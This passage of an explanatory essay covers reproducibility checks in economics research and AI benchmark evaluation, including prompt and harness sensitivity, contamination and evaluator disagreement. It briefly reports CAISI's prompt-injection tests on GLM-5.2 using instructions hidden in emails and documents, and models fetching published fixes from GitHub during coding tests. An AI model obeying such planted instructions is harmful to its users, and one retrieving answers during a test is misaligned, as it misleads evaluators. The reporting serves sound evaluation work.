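These are percentages of the 67 reports, since some articles had more than one team. Between the raw data and the final dataset, researchers exclude participants, construct variables and decide what counts as a valid answer, so a journal that reruns only the final analysis will miss mistakes made in those steps. Full raw data were available for only 46.3% of the articles, and full cleaning scripts for the same share, so many of the failures in the second row probably came from missing files.

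About 63% of the articles had at least one coding error or reporting inconsistency. Most were minor, but 40.5% of the flagged articles, or about a quarter of all those checked, had a problem that could affect the estimates, their significance or their interpretation. Of the packages with a clear README file, 87.5% were fully reproducible from the final data, compared with about half of the rest. But only 16 packages had one, and Brodeur and colleagues warn that a clear README may simply be a sign of an organised team.

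They also looked for departures from preregistered plans, which a rerun can't detect because it compares the code with the article, not with the plan. Fifty of the 67 reports covered articles with a preregistered study. In 42 of these, the published work departed from the plan, and 17 of the 42 disclosed none of their departures.

### 3,460 articles with discrepancies

Economics journals look much worse in one recent count. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) had a large language model work through 4,452 replication packages (the files that authors deposit with a journal) from five leading economics journals. The model flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices, or 78%.

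A discrepancy in this count is a mismatch between what the authors published and what the workflow calculates from their files. An article is counted if it has at least one discrepancy, whether in the article itself or its online appendix, so the total combines slips in appendix tables with errors in main results. The total may change because the work is continuing and is less complete for appendices than for articles.

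Counting articles with at least one mismatch produces a high rate even when nearly every number matches. Suppose an article and its appendix contain 200 numbers, each with an independent 99% chance of matching. The chance of at least one mismatch is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If someone checks only three of them, the chance of finding a mismatch is about 3%.

*Scaling Reproducibility* (2026) took the second approach. Its AI-assisted workflow checked up to three main specifications per paper in 92 studies that used instrumental variables, a method for estimating causal effects. It succeeded for 87% of the studies and failed on the rest because their files were incomplete. The two projects covered different papers, but much of the contrast probably comes from how much of each paper they checked.

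The number of issues flagged is also a poor guide to how many papers are badly wrong. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes results from an exercise by *The Economist* and Refine, a company that verifies research. They used several AI models and a human reviewer to examine 100 papers that the top five economics journals accepted in 2026. They flagged 4,158 issues, more than 40 per paper on average, but only one paper in ten had a grave error.

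Some reruns have an easier target. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), AI agents first have to match each paper's headline coefficients to within 15%, and they match them almost exactly. When a package contains neither published values nor a log of results, the agents try to match the output of the package's code. Matching that output confirms that the agents have understood the code, but it can't reveal whether the code and the paper disagree.

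Schwartz and colleagues also tested how sensitive the results were to small changes in the data. In 963 of 1,908 articles, removing a single unit of the data changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. But an article counted if any one of its estimates changed that much, and small estimates are easy to double. If a coached pupil scored 50 points above the group's average, removing that pupil would lower the average by about 0.25 points. The main result would fall only from 5 points to about 4.75, while a gap of 0.2 points in a minor comparison would change sign.

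### The same papers under different checks

Separate projects can't show whether papers that fail one check also fail another. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026) applied two checks to the same 110 articles from 12 journals that require authors to share data and code. Teams could reproduce the published results about 85% of the time. In the reanalyses, 72% of the significant estimates stayed significant in the original direction.

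Many articles that passed the first check lost significant results in the second. Only 3.6% of the articles kept all of their significant results, although just three lost all of them. Several independent teams then looked for characteristics associated with robustness, and found no relationship with whether the authors had supplied raw data or cleaning code. Sharing these materials helps people rerun an analysis, but apparently doesn't make the results more robust.

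When teams in the same project brought in new data, 87% of the significant results held up, a higher share than in the reanalyses, although new data are usually expected to be the harder test. But the new data included more recent waves of surveys, and a new wave often shares the old one's questions and confounders, as in the keen-parents version of the coaching study. The teams also mostly chose which articles to check, and the paper warns that its sample may give an optimistic upper bound on reproducibility.

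The Center for Open Science says that the three checks capture distinct aspects of credibility. Its main evidence is *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), which combined the results from SCORE and found correlations of 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23 between pairs of checks. Even the largest of these is weak. If half of all papers passed each of two checks, a correlation of 0.30 would mean that a paper that passed the first had a 65% chance of passing the second, compared with 35% for a paper that failed the first. With a correlation of −0.23, a paper that failed the first check would be more likely to pass the second than one that passed the first.

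These figures come from few papers. SCORE reran 143, reanalysed 100 and replicated 164, so a correlation that involves reanalysis can cover at most 100 papers, and the correlation between reruns and new data at most 143. The actual overlap may be smaller. A correlation of 0.30 has a 95% interval of about 0.11 to 0.47 with 100 papers, and about 0.02 to 0.53 with 50.

Selection also distorts one of the three correlations because, as Abatayo and colleagues point out, SCORE chose claims for reanalysis partly according to whether they had passed the rerun. Suppose 70 of 100 papers pass the rerun, and 80% of those are robust, compared with 40% of the 30 that fail. The correlation is 0.39. If the project leaves out 25 of the 30 failures, the correlation among the remaining papers falls to about 0.24, although nothing about the papers has changed.

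This kind of selection is common and reasonable, because nobody wants to test variations on code that doesn't produce the published result. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) lets only fully reproduced findings into its tests of alternative choices, and *When AI Analysts Disagree* has a similar requirement. But this design can't show whether papers that fail a rerun are also more fragile, because that would require reanalysing those papers too.

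Noise weakens the correlations further. SCORE usually had one replication per claim and about five analysts, so a second round would have given somewhat different verdicts. If two rounds of the same check correlated at only 0.5, for both checks, a true correlation of 0.60 between the qualities they measure would appear as 0.30. The SCORE results are therefore good evidence that one check is a poor substitute for another as researchers now carry them out, but much weaker evidence that sound code, robust analysis and real effects are only weakly related.

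The comparison between fields also suggests that the checks respond to different things. In SCORE, education had the highest replication rate but the lowest reproducibility rate, 25%. Economics had the lowest replication rate but nearly the highest reproducibility rate, 70%. The estimates are imprecise, but an obvious explanation for economics' high reproducibility rate is that more of its journals require authors to share files, which does not make an economic relationship hold in new data.

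*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* reports on a partly automated biology project that tested published statements in the laboratory. The project found significant evidence of repeatability, in the chemists' sense, for 43 statements, but evidence that results were reproducible or robust for only 22.

### What a single rate hides

Horizons' *Reproducibility isn't everything*, a magazine article about SCORE, opens with the claim that "only half of studies in the social sciences demonstrate reproducibility". Two SCORE results fit this description. About 49% of papers replicated with new data, and 54% of the reruns matched precisely. The two figures are close by coincidence. Better file-sharing could raise the second, while raising the first would probably require larger studies and less selective publication.

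Separate rates for each check don't show how many papers pass all of them. In SCORE, 74% of papers approximately passed the rerun, most analysts supported the original conclusion for 80% of claims, and 49% of papers replicated. If all three rates applied to the same papers, the share that passed everything could be anywhere from 3% to 49%. It would be 29% if the checks were independent, and the weak correlations between them suggest a figure near the middle of the range.

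The rate also depends on what counts as success, as SCORE's 13 measures showed. Villaseñor and Nax (2026), in *A meta-perspective on reproducibility and replication rates*, compared 31 replication projects and two common criteria: significance in the original direction, and overlap between the confidence intervals of the two studies. Overlap is easy to achieve. For two coaching studies with 400 pupils each, a difference of 6.9 points between the estimates would be statistically significant, but the intervals would overlap until the difference reached 9.8 points.

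Buzbas and Devezer's point about yes-or-no verdicts also applies to the share of claims that are true, because a rate of 50% can describe very different bodies of research. If *s* is the share of claims that are true, and each replication has the same power, the expected rate is:

rate = s × power + (1 − s) × 2.5%

The 2.5% is the chance that a false claim will produce a significant result in the original direction. The replication rate is 50% if every claim is true and the replications have 50% power. It is also about 50% if just under half of the claims are true and the replications almost never miss a real effect. The replicators need bigger samples in the first case, but the second is a serious problem for the original researchers because more than half of their claims are false.

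Villaseñor and Nax found that reported rates varied a lot between projects, and within projects when the criterion changed, but did not improve overall over time. The pattern of the overlap-based rates suggested that researchers may selectively report the more extreme ones. If so, studies of replication have the publication bias they were meant to expose.

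## Replication and robustness in AI evaluation

The checks so far have tested claims about people, but they also apply to claims about AI models, such as a model's score on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test tasks. Neutral labels are especially useful here because machine-learning researchers helped reverse the meanings of "replication" and "reproduction".

Suppose a developer reports that its model scores 70% on a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. That number depends on seven things:

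- the model version
- the tasks
- the prompt, which presents each task and tells the model how to answer
- the sampling settings, such as *temperature*, which controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words
- the tools the model can use and the software around it, together known as the *harness* or scaffold
- the number of attempts at each task, and the rule for combining them
- the grader, which may be a program, a person or a second model

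The *set-up* is everything except the model and the tasks. The tasks correspond to the pupils in the coaching study, and the set-up to the specification.

| What changes | Coaching counterpart | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: same saved answers, same grader | Running the code again on the files | Rerun |
| Nothing, but the model attempts the tasks again | The same pupils resit the test | Rerun, with some luck involved |
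| The tasks: 500 fresh ones from the same source | 400 new pupils in city A | Repeat study |
| The grader, applied to the saved answers | A new specification | Reanalysis |
| The prompt, sampling settings, harness or number of attempts | A new specification | Reanalysis, with new answers |
| The kind of task, such as another programming language | City B | Extension |
| The model version | The same city years later | Extension |
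| The whole benchmark, for another that tests the same skill | Spoken problems | New test |

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, use "rerun" for the second row. A language model's answers vary between runs even when nothing has been changed, so its score varies too. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, using three models and two harnesses. The score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation was more than 1.5 points even at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove most of the randomness. A different number therefore proves a mistake only if the checker rescored the saved answers.

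The row for prompts and harnesses is debatable. A new regression reuses the pupils' answers, but a new prompt makes the model produce new ones, a little like giving the pupils the same questions on a differently designed exam paper. Changing the prompt or harness counts as a reanalysis here because the tasks stay the same and only the method of turning them into a score changes.

### What the tasks stand for

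The coaching researchers knew their population, the pupils of city A, but it is often unclear what population, if any, a benchmark's tasks are sampled from. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, how well a model does on the benchmark's own questions, from *generalized accuracy*, how well it would do on the wider set of similar questions.

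Suppose the model always solves 300 of the 500 tasks, always fails another 100, and solves each of the last 100 half the time. Its expected accuracy on the benchmark is 70%, and a single run has a standard error of 1 point, all of it from the last 100 tasks. If the 500 tasks are a random sample from a larger set, the standard error for accuracy on the larger set is about 2 points, because a different 500 might have been easier or harder. Averaging ten runs cuts the first standard error to about 0.3 points but the second only to about 1.8. More runs don't reduce the error from the choice of tasks, just as the chemist's 100 titrations in one laboratory don't reduce errors specific to that laboratory.

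NIST tested 22 models on three benchmarks and showed that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual standard error, which is the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions, gives a valid confidence interval for generalized accuracy but one that is too wide for benchmark accuracy.

Machery's question about random and fixed factors applies here too. If the 500 tasks are the whole target, a run on fresh tasks is an extension, and a different score doesn't contradict the original, whereas if the tasks are a sample, the new run is a repeat study. A developer who writes "70% on this benchmark" seems to treat the tasks as the whole target, while "solves 70% of software bugs" implies that they are a sample.

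It can be hard to say what population a benchmark's tasks are a sample of. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 popular code repositories, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models. People then kept only the well-specified tasks. The tasks are not a random sample of all software bugs, so the interval for generalized accuracy describes an imaginary collection of similar tasks.

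### Three scores for one model

Suppose a second group writes 500 fresh tasks in the same way as the originals, keeps the set-up, and gets 66%. This repeat study tests what Goodman calls results reproducibility. The score is 4 points lower than the original, with a standard error of about 2.9 for the difference, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. The two scores are compatible, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 10 points, so the fresh tasks could also be much harder for this model.

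A third group returns to the original 500 tasks, asks for the answers in a different format, and gets 61%. Because the tasks are the same, the group can compare the two runs task by task. Suppose the model solved 65 tasks only with the old format and 20 only with the new one. If the formats were equally good, those 85 tasks should have split about evenly. A split of 65 to 20 would then be extremely unlikely, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the 9-point drop.

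The drop shows that the score depends on the format. It doesn't show that the developer made a mistake, because anyone who uses the developer's format should still get about 70%. Nor does it show that the model is worse at programming than the developer said. If 40 of the 65 lost answers were correct programs that the grader couldn't read because of their layout, counting them would bring the score back to 69%.

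The result also doesn't establish which score is correct. A dozen reasonable formats would give a dozen different scores, as in a multiverse analysis, and the developer may have tried several and reported the highest.

### What the developer claimed

Whether the 61% contradicts the developer depends on what the developer claimed. "This model scores 70% under this set-up" is a claim about one set-up, so a result from a better or worse one doesn't contradict it. "This model solves 70% of tasks like these" implies that the format shouldn't matter much, so the 61% is evidence against it.

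The claim "this model cannot do the task" covers every set-up, so one set-up under which the model does the task refutes it. In Clemens's scheme, a critic who changed the prompt could say only that the original finding was "not robust". That is too weak here, because changing the set-up tests the claim itself.

A low score is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, points out that a prompt that works badly for a model reveals little about what the model could do with a suitable one. Evaluators therefore try to draw out a model's best performance, which is called *capability elicitation*.

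The same goes for claims that a model is secure. CAISI tested whether attackers could hijack GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, by hiding instructions in emails, calendar events and documents. It tried the best of 31 public attacks, and none worked. This supports the claim that known attacks fail, but not that nobody can hijack the model. CAISI also used an automated system that kept refining its attacks, and GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more rounds than other open-weight models but fewer than closed American ones.

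A success under a new set-up refutes a claim that a model can't do a task only if the model didn't succeed by chance or because the set-up contained the answer. A model that guesses correctly 5% of the time has about a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts, so the number of attempts matters. Set-ups contain the answer more often than one might expect.

### How far prompts and graders move a score

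Older models could be extremely sensitive to prompt format. *EvalSafetyGap* describes a study by Sclar and colleagues in which small formatting changes moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 points. For GPT-3.5, the largest spread was 56 points, but the median across 53 tasks was 6.4. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports a 30-point shift from changing only the separator between worked examples in a prompt.

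Some of this sensitivity comes from the grader. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) collected 140,000 outputs from four models on seven tasks, with five ways of asking for the answer. Much of the difference in accuracy came from whether a program could find the answer in the output. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) replaced simple text-matching rules with a second language model as grader, and one model's accuracy then had a standard deviation of only half a point across prompts. Human graders largely agreed with the second model. In such cases, a reanalysis of the saved answers would remove most of the apparent effect of the prompt.

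Prompts seem to matter less for newer models on simple tests. The research group Epoch AI ran OpenAI's gpt-oss with different prompts and temperatures on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but with so few questions the differences weren't statistically significant, and scores varied about as much between runs of the same set-up.

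CAISI found that GLM-5.2's scores on three mathematics benchmarks were 5–10% lower without a prompt recommended by its developer, Z.ai. The prompt asked only for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Without it, GLM-5.2 would have ranked last on all three benchmarks instead of roughly level with the four other models in CAISI's comparison.

Graders can also make errors unrelated to format, and a rerun repeats these errors exactly. Programming benchmarks usually grade a model's code by running tests on it, and weak tests can pass incorrect code. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) cites a project that added stronger tests to two versions of SWE-bench, which changed the rankings in about 25–41% of cases. An audit described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark, are broken.

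### How far the harness moves a score

Some of the largest published differences in scores come from the harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) reports gaps of 20 points or more for Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Differences this large could easily change which of two models looks better.

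Most such comparisons run each combination only once, so they can't separate the effect of the harness from luck. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) shows how large this problem can be with small samples. On a 15-task test, changing the harness moved one model's score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1, or four tasks. Repeating a single trial moved the score by 0.133, or two tasks.

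Liu and Han designed their study to test replication and robustness separately. They ran seven models in three widely used harnesses (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode), then reran the same combinations. On the 45 hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified, the median share of tasks whose outcome changed was 13% for a rerun, 13% for a change of harness and 26% for a change of model.

On the larger set of 445 problems, they could show that eight of twelve differences between harnesses were smaller than 5 points. In the first run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on these problems, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant. A team that had done only the second run could have published the 3.4-point gap as an effect of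 the harness.

Some effects were real but depended on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other two, probably because it didn't let the model continue when a response hit the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent in two runs on the 45 hardest problems, but the gap was less than 2 points on the larger set.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) also found small effects. For two models on 642 tasks, only one of six pairs of harnesses differed significantly, by 1.7 points. The choice of harness probably matters less among mature products than the most striking examples suggest, since people cite those examples for their large gaps. A poor connection between harness and benchmark can have a much larger effect. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one.

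How closely model rankings agree across harnesses also depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimated this agreement for several benchmarks, with higher values meaning closer agreement, and the estimates ran from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. The paper recommends testing models in several harnesses if the claim is about the model. If the claim is about a product that combines a model with a harness, the harness is part of what the evaluator is measuring.

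The computing resources available during a test can also affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. Anthropic's system shut down a task as soon as it exceeded its stated memory, while the leaderboard's system allowed brief excesses. Anthropic then ran the same model, harness and tasks at six resource levels. Up to about three times the stated amount, extra resources mainly corrected a fault in the testing by preventing crashes, and the scores didn't change detectably. Beyond that, extra resources made the test easier because the model could use methods that need a lot of memory, and the gap between the strictest and the unlimited setting reached 6 points.

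### When outsiders get a different score

In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. DeepSeek had reported 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified, and CAISI got 74%. CAISI says it tends to get lower scores on this benchmark than other evaluators do, probably because of differences in the system prompt, the harness and the limit on how much text a model may process. It ran the downloaded weights on its own servers with the developer's recommended settings. To rule out errors in this setup, it also reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond.

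Replicating the 80.6% would require using DeepSeek's prompt, harness and limits, so CAISI's 74% is not a failed replication. It shows that 80.6% isn't the score to expect under other reasonable conditions, which matters to anyone who plans to use the model in their own software.

CAISI also disputed a broader claim, about how far V4 Pro trailed American models. DeepSeek's figures put it level with models about two months old, while CAISI's put it about eight months behind the frontier. Part of CAISI's evidence was PortBench, a private benchmark that DeepSeek couldn't have seen. V4 Pro was 5 points behind Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified but 16 points behind on PortBench. The wider gap could mean that V4 Pro had benefited from familiarity with public tests, or just that it is weaker at translating programs from one programming language to another, which is what PortBench tests.

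An earlier case involved OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI said in December 2024 that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems, but Epoch AI's tests in April 2025 put the figure closer to 10%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* explains that OpenAI had tested a pre-release version of the model and that the set of problems had since changed. Because both the model and the problems were different, Epoch's result couldn't show that OpenAI's number was wrong, but readers who assumed that the released model would solve 25% had good reason to feel misled.

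Results agree more closely on simple tests. Epoch AI compared developers' GPQA-Diamond scores with its own for eight models, one from each company, and found no significant differences. The largest gap was 2.8 points, for Llama 4 Maverick. Epoch's standard errors were 2 to 3 points, so the comparison could have missed an exaggeration of 4 or 5 points, but it rules out anything much larger. GPQA-Diamond has no harness, and its grader only has to read the letter of the chosen answer, so two evaluations have few ways to differ.

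### Models that disappear

All of these checks need the original model. A company that offers a model only through its own servers can update or withdraw it, and then nobody outside the company can rerun the evaluation. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists changes between model versions as one cause of unstable benchmark results.

A model can change a lot even if its name hardly does. FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* reports that this version scored 87.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while the earlier preview scored 72.1%. The developer marked the update by putting a date in the name. If it had updated the model silently, someone who tested it before and after would have found a 16-point difference and been unable to tell whether the first score was wrong or the model had improved. Critics therefore cannot meet Clemens's burden of proof when a model is updated silently.

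Open weights help with replication, but the same weights can behave differently on different companies' servers. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through a range of providers. Some providers returned errors or cut answers short, and one ignored the reasoning effort setting, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Epoch considers the choice of provider the biggest source of variation for open models.

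Harnesses change even faster. Liu and Han cite research showing that popular ones get more than two new versions a day. Once a model or harness is gone, outsiders can check only what the evaluators saved. If the evaluators kept the full answers, others can rescore them or try another grader.

### Tasks that leak

A different problem arises when benchmark tasks and their solutions were in a model's training data. The model may recall the answers instead of working them out. If it does, the score will hold up over any number of reruns, just as the coaching result held up in every repeat study in which keen parents signed their children up.

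Changing the harness doesn't do much to reveal contamination either. *BenchChecker* (2026) identified contaminated tasks in two programming benchmarks and recalculated the top ten entries' scores without them. The scores fell by up to 11.8% of their value on SWE-bench Verified and by up to 55.9% on Multi-SWE-bench. Among the top entries on Multi-SWE-bench, the scores of those that used the same model in different harnesses fell by amounts within 3.3 percentage points of each other, so results would have looked stable across harnesses despite the contamination.

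Answers can also leak during a test. In Liu and Han's early runs, which allowed web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that in SWE-bench Pro's original environment, the correct solution could be in the project's version history. On 44 tasks, all eight models scored lower in a corrected environment, by 11.4 to 29.5 points, and the drop was statistically significant for five of them.

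These findings are easy to overstate. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) distinguishes whether the solutions were available for training, whether the model could reach them during the test, and whether the harness put them in front of the model. It found that many benchmarks were exposed but confirmed fewer incidents. A model might also do worse on tasks from outside a benchmark because they are longer or less clearly written.

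A repeat study with fresh tasks is the natural test for leaks, but it needs many tasks. The 66% in the example could mean that leaked answers added 4 points to the original score, or it could be bad luck. As with the coaching studies, a larger second sample helps only up to a point. Even with unlimited fresh tasks, the second group would have only about a 50% chance of detecting a true 4-point difference.

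Private tests avoid the problem, and governments are building them. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, starting with models that process images and text. But outsiders can't rerun a private test, so they have to trust the evaluator, as readers once had to trust economists who didn't share their data.

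### What evaluators should report

Official guidance on all this is recent. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft for public comment in January 2026, and following it is voluntary. The International Network's document, from July 2026, builds on that draft. It tells evaluators to:

- decide what they are measuring, and why, before they start
- run several trials per task and report standard errors or confidence intervals
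- record the model version, the provider, the exact code, the prompts and the inference settings
- keep the full logs of what the model and the grader produced
- check that the model is working properly by comparing early results with published scores

The network's guidance mainly covers question-and-answer tests and refers readers elsewhere for evaluations that use a harness, where much of the variation arises. *EvalSafetyGap* adds task order, the number of prompt variants and the rule for combining their results. Liu and Han want every reported difference between harnesses to come with a rerun of the same combination. Anthropic suggests treating leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points sceptically until the evaluators have documented and matched their configurations.

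Some evaluators already publish most of this. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives its prompts, its rules for finding the answer in a model's output, and the version of each benchmark. CAISI's reports give error bars and describe the harness, limits and hardware. Research papers are less consistent. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) found that the original SWE-bench paper didn't specify a fixed version of its dataset or grader, although the audit notes that the paper predates most of the harnesses now used with it.

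The guidance also covers developers who try several prompts and report the best result. The International Network says that tuning a prompt on the tasks used for the final score is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in capability elicitation. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final score. With 500 tasks, that leaves 100 to 150 for the final score and raises its standard error from about 2 points to about 4. An evaluator with a small benchmark therefore has to choose between a precise score that tuning may have inflated and a fairer one too imprecise to distinguish 70% from 63%.
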